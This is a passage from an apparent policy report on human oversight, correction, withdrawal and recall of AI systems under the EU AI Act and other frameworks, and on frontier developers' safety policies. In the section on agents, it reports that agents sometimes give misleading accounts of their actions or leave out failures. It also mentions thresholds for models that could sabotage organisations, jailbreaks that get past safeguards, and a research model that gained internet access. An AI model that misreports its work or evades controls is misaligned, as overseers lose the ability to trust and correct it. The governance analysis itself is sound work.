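Among Green's critics, Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed and think it premature to dismiss oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. Oversight has sometimes succeeded, and Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But a few successes do not justify a general rule that assumes oversight works, and the three newer experiments mostly support Green's claim about the first flaw.

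The structure of the AI Act provides a better reply to the second flaw. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a high-risk system as high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A provider therefore can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer. It must also meet separate requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. This makes the loophole Green describes much narrower than under Article 22 of the GDPR, where the presence of a person can decide whether the protection applies.

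The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a milder conclusion. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It also cites cases where oversight worked, and argues that the law should require tests of whether oversight works. This requirement is close to the first half of Green's proposal and would be easier to apply to a private hospital, which has no electorate to approve its software.

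Green's objection is strongest where a use is lawful because a human reviews it. But it overlooks the patient who wants to contest a ranking and needs a person with the power to change it, even if that person doesn't improve the tool's average accuracy. This need supports a right to appeal but does little to justify having a nurse glance at every score.

### How to test compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The first is a checklist, which covers items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have been trained on automation bias. A checklist is cheap and easy to repeat, but a company can tick every item and still have overseers who catch no errors. The second is an experiment in which overseers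 watch the system for a set time and a tester counts how many faulty outputs they detect and correct. This measures whether oversight is effective, which is the purpose of Article 14, but it requires specialist staff, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after the next software update.

Some requirements are hard to assess with either method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once, so testers may disagree about which outputs are faulty. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. They suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

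An experiment on the triage tool would have to measure both how often the nurse accepts wrong scores and how often she rejects correct ones, because a test with only wrong scores would reward a nurse who rejects everything. Natural errors are too rare for a short test, since 100 ordinary scores would include about two. The tester would have to plant some, much as AESIA's forced-error mode does, and remove them before they affect a real patient. A nurse who knows that a test is under way, or who has just found three mistakes, will probably look harder than usual, so the result is better read as an upper limit on the share of errors she normally catches. Planting a few errors at random over several months would give a more realistic figure.

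The hospital should then put the two rates and the tool's current error rate into the calculation above. It would need to repeat this whenever the provider updates the tool. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require such a test.

### When an agent acts faster than a person can read

All of this assumes that outputs wait for a reviewer, but many of an agent's actions take effect immediately. Suppose an agent that orders a hospital's supplies takes 3,000 steps in a night. A manager who needs 20 seconds to read each step would take almost 17 hours to review them all. By the time she finds a wrong order, it may be too late to override it, and a stop button helps only if she notices the problem while the agent is still running.

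*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the usual approach, asking users to approve steps as they come up, wears them out. After many harmless requests, people stop reading them, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan to predict what it will do. Over time, people who delegate a task also lose the skill needed to judge it. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, some of it on older kinds of automation. It recommends pauses at decisive moments, rotation of overseers and regular practice of the underlying work. These remedies are sensible but still need testing on agents.

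A better display may not be enough to make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the standard display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

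Many companies have avoided the problem by keeping their agents on short runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A buyer comparing only accuracy would miss a large difference in staffing costs.

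For longer runs, the manager has to stop reviewing every step and decide in advance where the agent must wait. Singapore's framework takes this approach, and Article 14 leaves room for it by requiring measures that match a system's level of autonomy. If the agent can search catalogues freely but needs her approval for unusual or expensive orders, she might see 40 requests a night, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes each. Automatic limits, such as a spending cap, can cover the steps in between. They can't replace the manager under Article 14, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system. ISO/IEC's specification on controllability also allows a machine to be the controller. A supply agent is unlikely to be high-risk, so its owner would be free to choose either kind of controller.

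The checkpoints work only if the manager can judge what she approves. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their actions or leave out failures. The approval screen should therefore show her the order's supplier, quantity and price, taken directly from the purchasing system, and not just the agent's summary.

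## Correction, withdrawal and recall

An override changes only one score, so if the triage tool ranks heart-attack patients too low in every hospital that uses it, somebody has to repair the tool or take it out of use. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of removal in more than half of the publicly reported incidents they studied. The frameworks differ on what triggers repair or removal and who decides. Few deal with the people who depend on the system in the meantime.

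### The provider's duty under Article 20

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to act immediately if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the AI Act. The provider must bring the system into conformity, or withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the authorities and investigate the causes with any deployer who reported the problem. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, these duties take effect at the same time as the other delayed high-risk rules.

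The duty to correct arises when a system breaches the Act, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Even a gap in the technical documentation counts, though the appropriate correction is then to fill the gap. The words "reason to consider" also cover a software firm that has received complaints from twenty hospitals but has drawn no conclusion from them. A triage tool that meets every requirement but harms patients does not trigger the duty. An authority can still act under Article 82, which covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but present a risk.

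The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as a measure meant to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as a measure meant to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. If a software firm only withdraws a triage tool, new hospitals cannot buy it, but existing customers can keep using it. Patients at those hospitals are safer only if the firm also repairs or recalls the tool.

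Both definitions cover any measure "aiming" at the result. A firm that sends every hospital a recall notice has therefore arguably recalled the tool, even if some hospitals ignore it.

### How an authority can force a removal

If the provider does nothing, a national market surveillance authority can follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*:

1. The authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.
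2. If it finds a breach, it requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The operator may be the provider, but also an importer, a distributor or the deployer. The authority can set the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days or any shorter period in the law for that product.
3. The operator must correct every affected system that it has supplied in the Union. If the breach extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
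4. If the operator doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority itself restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls the system on its national market.
5. The Commission and the other national authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified.

The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but authorities can't yet use it to enforce the high-risk requirements. A recital reproduced by Springlex extends it to prohibited systems and to systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk, which are its main practical uses for now. For example, an authority could order the withdrawal of an app built to make sexual images of real people without their consent, because such systems have been banned since 2 December 2026.

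The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a company does not carry out a corrective order, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach by such a company must ask the AI Office to act and may wait four months to hear whether it will.

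For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but it can request a recall whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". As written, the text sets the loosest condition for the most drastic measure.

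The Act allows the Commission to fine providers that refuse a "request", even though the word suggests that they may. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also treats these requests as a way of enforcing the rules, and gives providers procedural rights in return. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

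Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for systems, so it is less clear what recalling a model involves. If the AI company had to recall the model behind the triage tool, the tool would stop working even if the software firm had breached nothing. Article 93 gives the firm no notice period and no say in the dialogue.

### Product law and a service updated every week

The EU legislature took this vocabulary from the law on physical products. Article 79 defines risk by reference to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which governs market surveillance of products in general. A lift manufacturer sells separate units, so it can stop selling those in the warehouse and retrieve those already in buildings.

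The software firm might instead run the triage tool on its own servers and update it every Monday. In one respect the law suits this service better than it suits lifts, because the firm can correct the tool for all its customers at once. Withdrawal and recall also remain distinct, since the firm can withdraw the tool by refusing new customers or recall it by cutting off existing ones.

Updates cause the difficulties. An authority that starts an evaluation in March may find in April that the version it examined no longer exists. The firm will say that it has fixed the fault, and the authority must then test the new version or show that the fault remains. Even the 15-working-day limit leaves time for three updates.

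A repair can also require a new conformity assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the firm retrains the tool to rank heart-attack patients correctly, it may need to reassess the tool before hospitals can use it again, although Article 20 requires immediate action. Disabling the tool before repairing it is the safest course but also the hardest on the hospitals. A firm can avoid some reassessments by describing likely kinds of update in its initial assessment.

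The exemption for systems already on sale fits hosted services worst. Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment limits it to "units" whose design "remains unchanged", but under the amended Article 111 the exemption ends only after "significant changes". A hosted tool has no units, and its provider could argue that none of fifty weekly updates was significant, even if together they produced a different tool. If that argument succeeded, Article 20 would not apply to the tool unless it was intended for public authorities.

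The new ban on sexual material is the only part of the amendment that adjusts the duty to correct to how a provider distributes its system. Recital 12 calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given the release strategy, including open-source release. The same approach would make sense for Article 20.

### Triggers and decision-makers in other frameworks

The NIST framework leaves decisions about correction, withdrawal and recall to the organisation. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* gives the wording of the framework's outcomes. Under MANAGE 2.3, organisations follow procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk, but these do not necessarily involve removing a system. MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are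 inconsistent with its intended use.

NIST's explanatory note, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, equates superseding with bypassing. A hospital could bypass the triage tool by ranking patients with its old paper form while the tool kept running. The note also says that performance inconsistent with intended use is not always harmful, so deciding whether to act on it requires judgment. NIST's voluntary Playbook, quoted in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, suggests protocols and metrics for making that decision. GOVERN 1.7 covers decommissioning even when the system has no fault, such as when an organisation retires it after buying a better one.

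Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 applies when there is a "nonconformity", meaning that a requirement has not been met, including one the organisation set for itself. The organisation must control and correct the failure, deal with its consequences and consider whether to remove the cause. It could satisfy an auditor by retraining staff or rewriting a procedure while keeping the system in use.

The US federal rule is stricter. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that does not perform at an appropriate level. Use stays suspended until the agency complies, and if the agency can't properly mitigate the risk, it must stop using the AI.

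One commenter on the Biden administration's earlier memorandum doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop. OMB (2024) relied partly on the AI in Government Act of 2020, which the Trump administration's M-25-21 also cites. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memoranda to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. The duty to stop has survived a change of government, but a person harmed by a federal AI system can't rely on the memorandum in court, because it creates no rights for the public.

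An agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive the minimum practices, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies must track these waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists 148 criteria in its technical standard for government AI and marks each as required or recommended. The standard requires corrective and preventive action after an incident. It also requires all seven criteria on decommissioning, which include analysing the impact of retiring the system and giving advance notice to those affected. It only recommends the ability to roll back to the last stable version, although rollback is often the quickest repair.

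Article 14 of China's Interim Measures requires providers to correct a model that generates unlawful content. It also sets out graduated steps that a provider can take against a customer who misuses the service, from issuing a warning to limiting functions to suspending or ending the service.

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Fallback, or harm from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider has reason to think a high-risk system breaches the Act | Provider | No rule; "as appropriate" leaves some room |
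| AI Act, Article 79 | Risk, followed by a finding of breach | National authority or AI Office | No rule; "appropriate" leaves some room |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate | Commission | No rule |
| NIST MANAGE 2.3 and 2.4 | Unknown risk; results inconsistent with intended use | The organisation | MANAGE 2.1 has it consider non-AI alternatives |
| NIST GOVERN 1.7 | Retirement for any reason | The organisation | Phase-out should be safe |
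| ISO/IEC 42001, Clause 10.2 | A nonconformity | The organisation | Covers consequences of the failure, not of stopping |
| M-25-21 | Inadequate performance or non-compliance in a high-impact use | The agency, with waivers by its Chief AI Officer | Agency must discontinue "safely" |
| Australia's technical standard | An incident, or a decision to retire the system | The agency | Continuity plan and impact analysis required |
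| China's Interim Measures, Article 14 | Unlawful content or use | Provider | No rule |

### Measures short of removal

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, propose a wider range of responses for developers of frontier models. They borrow from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for an incident, detect it, contain it and then restore service. Their measures fall into five groups:

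1. Restrictions on users, such as blocking some customers or admitting only approved ones.
2. Limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour or on the number of applications built on the model.
3. Restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs, preventing customers from training the model further or reducing how much text it can process at once.
4. Restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on browsing the web.
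5. Removal, from taking the model off the market to deleting it. Emergency shutdown belongs in this group.

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and users then build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, traces the culprits, and raises the limit again some months later.

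The main advantage of this range is that a developer can act earlier. Removal breaks customers' products and may drive them to a less cautious competitor, so a company will hesitate until the evidence is overwhelming. A filter is much less disruptive, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for severe ones. They want developers to set these thresholds in advance and to automate the response where a human decision would come too late. Removal also becomes more disruptive over time, as more products come to depend on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either.

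These measures suit hosted models because every request passes through servers that the developer or a partner controls. O'Brien and colleagues explicitly exclude open-source models, for which they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable. Most large-scale deployments run on cloud companies' hardware, so these companies could cut off a customer who runs a dangerous open model at scale, but not someone who runs it on a private machine.

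The paper addresses catastrophic risk and gives no data on how well the measures work. A later restatement, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that they depend on continuous logging and monitoring. The first group does little against an ordinary fault, since blocking some hospitals would not make the triage tool more accurate for the others. Restrictions on uses are more helpful there, because the software firm could bar the tool from ranking patients with chest pain and leave the rest running. Article 20 does not list partial restrictions, but a provider could defend one as a way of bringing the system into conformity if the breach concerned only that use.

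### A benefits office with no staff left

Suppose an AI system decides all 2,000 claims that a benefits office in an EU country receives each week. About 1,400 of the claimants are entitled to payment. An audit finds that the system wrongly refuses 80 of them every week. The office once had 50 caseworkers and now has six, who can each decide 40 claims a week.

If the office switches the system off, the six caseworkers decide 240 claims and the other 1,760 wait. About 1,230 of the people waiting are entitled to money, so each week without the system delays their payments to spare 80 people a wrongful refusal. A refusal may be worse than a delay, because some people never appeal, but families without savings can't wait long.

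A partial restriction works better. The system refuses 680 claims a week, which is too many for six caseworkers to review. But suppose the audit also finds that 70 of the 80 wrongful refusals occur among 200 refusals of people with irregular incomes. The caseworkers can decide those 200 claims by hand while the system handles the rest. About ten wrongful refusals a week would remain, plus any the caseworkers make.

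The AI Act makes it harder than it should be for a benefits office to stop an AI system's refusals without suspending the whole system. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits are high-risk, and if the office bought its system before December 2027, the provider and the office have until 2 August 2030 to comply. After that, Article 26 requires the office, as deployer, to suspend a system that may present a risk, even if it has no alternative. The office could argue that it need only suspend the refusals that cause the risk, but the article refers to the system as a whole.

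An authority acting under Article 79 has more freedom and could accept the partial restriction as appropriate corrective action. However, the limit of 15 working days is too short for the office to hire and train anyone.

Article 14 doesn't solve the problem either. A provider can meet its "safe state" requirement by making sure the software stops without losing or corrupting a claim. Claimants would still go unpaid, and the provider can't supply the missing caseworkers through the design of its product.

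M-25-21 would give a US federal agency in this position more flexibility. The memorandum applies to the functions that rely on AI rather than to the whole information system, so the agency could turn off automated refusals and keep the rest. The agency could also seek a waiver if stopping would do more harm than continuing, but its own official would decide whether its dependence justified the waiver.

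An exception for dependence would give the office that dismissed the most staff the strongest case for continuing to use a faulty system. It is better to require a fallback before the system goes live, while the office still has people who know the work. Australia's standard comes closest to this. It requires agencies to assess non-AI alternatives at the design stage and to plan before deployment how critical systems will keep operating during a disruption. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers write fallback plans into their contracts, with options such as an earlier model, conventional software or human operators. They admit that a contract may settle who is liable without preventing harm, since customers may neglect their backups. They add that, for some uses, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

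Keeping staff in reserve costs money, and the office presumably bought the system to save money. But the reserve could be smaller than the old workforce. Seventeen caseworkers could review all 680 weekly refusals by hand while the provider repaired the system, whereas deciding every claim would take 50. The office could also pay refused claimants provisionally until somebody had reviewed their cases, though it would not recover all the money. Article 26 does not require the office to keep a reserve or to make provisional payments.

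## Developers' own commitments to restrict or withdraw models

O'Brien and colleagues want AI developers to decide in advance which findings would lead them to restrict or remove a model. Several companies have partly done this in published frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability before any model has it, sets a threshold, and describes the safeguards it must have in place once a model crosses that threshold. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

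### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The others concern models that could sabotage the work of organisations that rely on them, and models that could automate research, especially on AI itself. For known weapons, the policy works as follows:

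1. Anthropic describes the harm. People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, use a model to make a weapon with catastrophic potential.
2. It sets the threshold at models that could significantly help such people.
3. It tests its models for this ability.
4. Above the threshold, it maintains safeguards. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users only, and a continuing search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the safeguards.

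Developers base the threshold on what a model can do so that they can act before the first attack. But tests before release can understate a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools or techniques. A released model can therefore cross a threshold without any change to its weights, and a policy that covered only the decision to release would not cover such a case.

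OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set conditions for releasing models that reach certain capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before a model with "High" capability is released, and also during development if the model has "Critical" capability. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, an internal body must approve a safety case before a model that has reached a "Critical Capability Level" becomes generally available. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

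Anthropic has also moved towards arguments of this kind. Its earlier policies listed the controls for each level of capability, but it now considers such lists too rigid for future models and instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. An argument can adapt to new evidence, while a list quickly goes out of date. However, someone has to judge whether the argument is sound, whereas anyone can check a list, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument.

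### What the companies promise after release

Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Each report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic must also track and report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it has described. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects deployment. Outside review is required only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

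Anthropic's policy contains no commitment to withdraw a released model. Its closest statement is that the company would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer.

OpenAI's governance framework provides for monitoring after release by classifiers, automated detection and human investigators, and for a plan to contain incidents. A model whose remaining risk is unacceptable "is not deployed" without further safeguards. This could be read to cover a model already in use, but OpenAI does not expressly commit to withdrawing one. It does record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. These conditions could serve as triggers for restricting the model, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to any particular response.

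For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI updates its risk report if it has reason to believe that its reasons for accepting a model's risk have been materially undermined. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception makes little sense if customers keep using the older model.

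If a researcher published a jailbreak that extracted weapons advice from a deployed model, Anthropic would have to restore the model's protections, because it has committed to keeping them at least as robust as before. It would also describe any noteworthy lapse in its next Risk Report. OpenAI would investigate under its incident plan and might have to reassess the risk. Either company could suspend the model during the repair, but neither policy requires it to, so a hospital whose triage tool runs on the model can't tell from these policies whether the tool would keep working.

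### When competitors do not follow

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. One measure that became a recommendation is a demanding security standard for preventing the theft of model weights.

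Anthropic's reason is that developers face a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that stopped can do less safety research.

Two commitments to delay remain. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

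- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

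If three companies had such models and one were careless, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. The policy therefore does not require a pause in this situation, even though its introduction warns about such a race. Anthropic would still make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor had adopted at similar cost, but it would not necessarily delay.

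OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also kept some flexibility in their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in the September 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

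The collective action argument is somewhat persuasive for training, where a company that stops for a year may never catch up. It is much weaker for withdrawing a faulty model after release. Taking the model offline for a week to repair its filters costs money and annoys customers, but it hardly affects which company leads the field. None of the companies has explained why its decision to withdraw a faulty model should depend on what a competitor does.

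### From the Seoul commitments to law

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, had no power to enforce the commitments. The companies agreed to define thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable and to publish how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is hard to reconcile with that last promise, because the company now holds back some models only if its competitors' position or conduct meets certain conditions.

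California's SB 53 made parts of this approach compulsory by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A framework must cover the developer's thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law lets companies set their own thresholds and does not require them to hold back a dangerous model, but a company that promises to do so in its framework is legally bound by that promise.

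The EU Code of Practice is stricter on this point. Signatories agree to respond to unacceptable systemic risk with measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk is binding.

| Element | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | Promised | Required; the company chooses the level | Agreed by signatories; the company sets the criteria |
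| Publish a framework | Promised | Required | Signatories publish a summary where necessary |
| Follow the framework | No enforcement | Required, with civil penalties | Commission can enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act |
| Hold back a model with unacceptable risk | Promised in the extreme case | Only if the company's framework provides for it | Agreed, including withdrawal or recall where necessary |

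Companies have also separated the documents that satisfy these laws from their better-known policies. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet SB 53 and the Code, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The companies' best-known promises may therefore fall outside the text that California can enforce most directly.

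At the highest tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's governance framework, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The framework does not tie this tier to any particular safeguard. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations", and the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach of those words. The attorney general might instead argue that the Preparedness Framework counts too, since OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. Another option might be to rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

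### What the companies did in 2026

In August OpenAI slowed its development of new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the company's published Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It also began to rewrite its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

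Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web reported that the company pointed to a 186-page risk report.

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes this pause and the controls the company has since introduced.

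On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents as voluntary steps that the company hopes to formalise. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

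None of these measures withdrew a model that customers were already using. A pause in training can reduce the risk from future models, but it doesn't help a hospital whose current tool is faulty. The pause in general release is closer to post-deployment control because it limits who can use a finished model, though it also leaves earlier models in place.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. Once someone decides to pause or stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. Output also stops if Control Room fails. OpenAI has not claimed the 35-second figure for the models customers use through its products.

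Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person, but 1,200 agents each taking one step every 12 seconds would complete about 3,500 more steps before they stopped. The time before anyone decides to stop them matters more. Nobody would have given the order to stop during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". New capabilities make models hard to analyse as rigorously as systems in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. To control a model after release, OpenAI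 would also have to reopen the safety case when evidence from customers contradicted it.

### Can a company bind itself?

Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A stronger version of this criticism is that a promise does not constrain a company that can rewrite it.

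Anthropic's record partly supports the critics. The company published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after reporting, on 10 February 2026, that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like.

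The person who led the rewrite reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* having pushed for the change for about a year, so the timing does not show that the difficulty caused the rewrite. They also point out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and accept that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Not every revision weakened the policy; version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review.

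Defenders of these policies reply that published commitments let outsiders see when a company breaks or weakens them. GovAI could identify the missing pause commitment because Anthropic had published both versions of its policy. In February 2026, within about a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with the model. OpenAI had publicly classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, so critics could compare the company's conduct with its own statement. OpenAI denied any violation, and Fortune described the case as a possible first test of the law.

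This reply holds for commitments that an outsider can check, such as a date, a duty to publish or a named safeguard. Anthropic's three-day delay counted as a failure only because the policy specified three months. The reply is much less convincing for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, because the company writes the argument, holds most of the evidence and decides whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees'. They may catch problems that the public can't, if they are free to publish their disagreements.

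Developers can also disclose changes late. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework with a justification, and OpenAI has adopted that period. Outsiders could therefore spend up to a month comparing a developer's conduct with a framework that no longer applies. Anthropic has a better rule for its voluntary policy, promising to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

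Commercial pressure may be a weaker excuse than the companies suggest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause, although one day's trading is little evidence of what a long pause would cost. Anthropic writes that outside bodies governing all frontier developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations, so the company and its critics disagree less about self-regulation than they appear to.

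Until such bodies exist, a company could make its policy more useful by committing in advance to a specific response for models already in use, such as limiting a model to verified customers if a serious jailbreak remained unfixed for 72 hours. Outsiders could check whether the company kept that promise, and California could enforce it if the company included it in its SB 53 framework. The law also gives companies a reason to avoid such promises, since precise promises are easier to break than vague ones.

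## Shutdown capability and the power to order a shutdown

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to switching off a released model, and no American law requires developers to be able to do so. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents this gap as a reason for federal legislation. The stop button requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems and will not take effect before December 2027.

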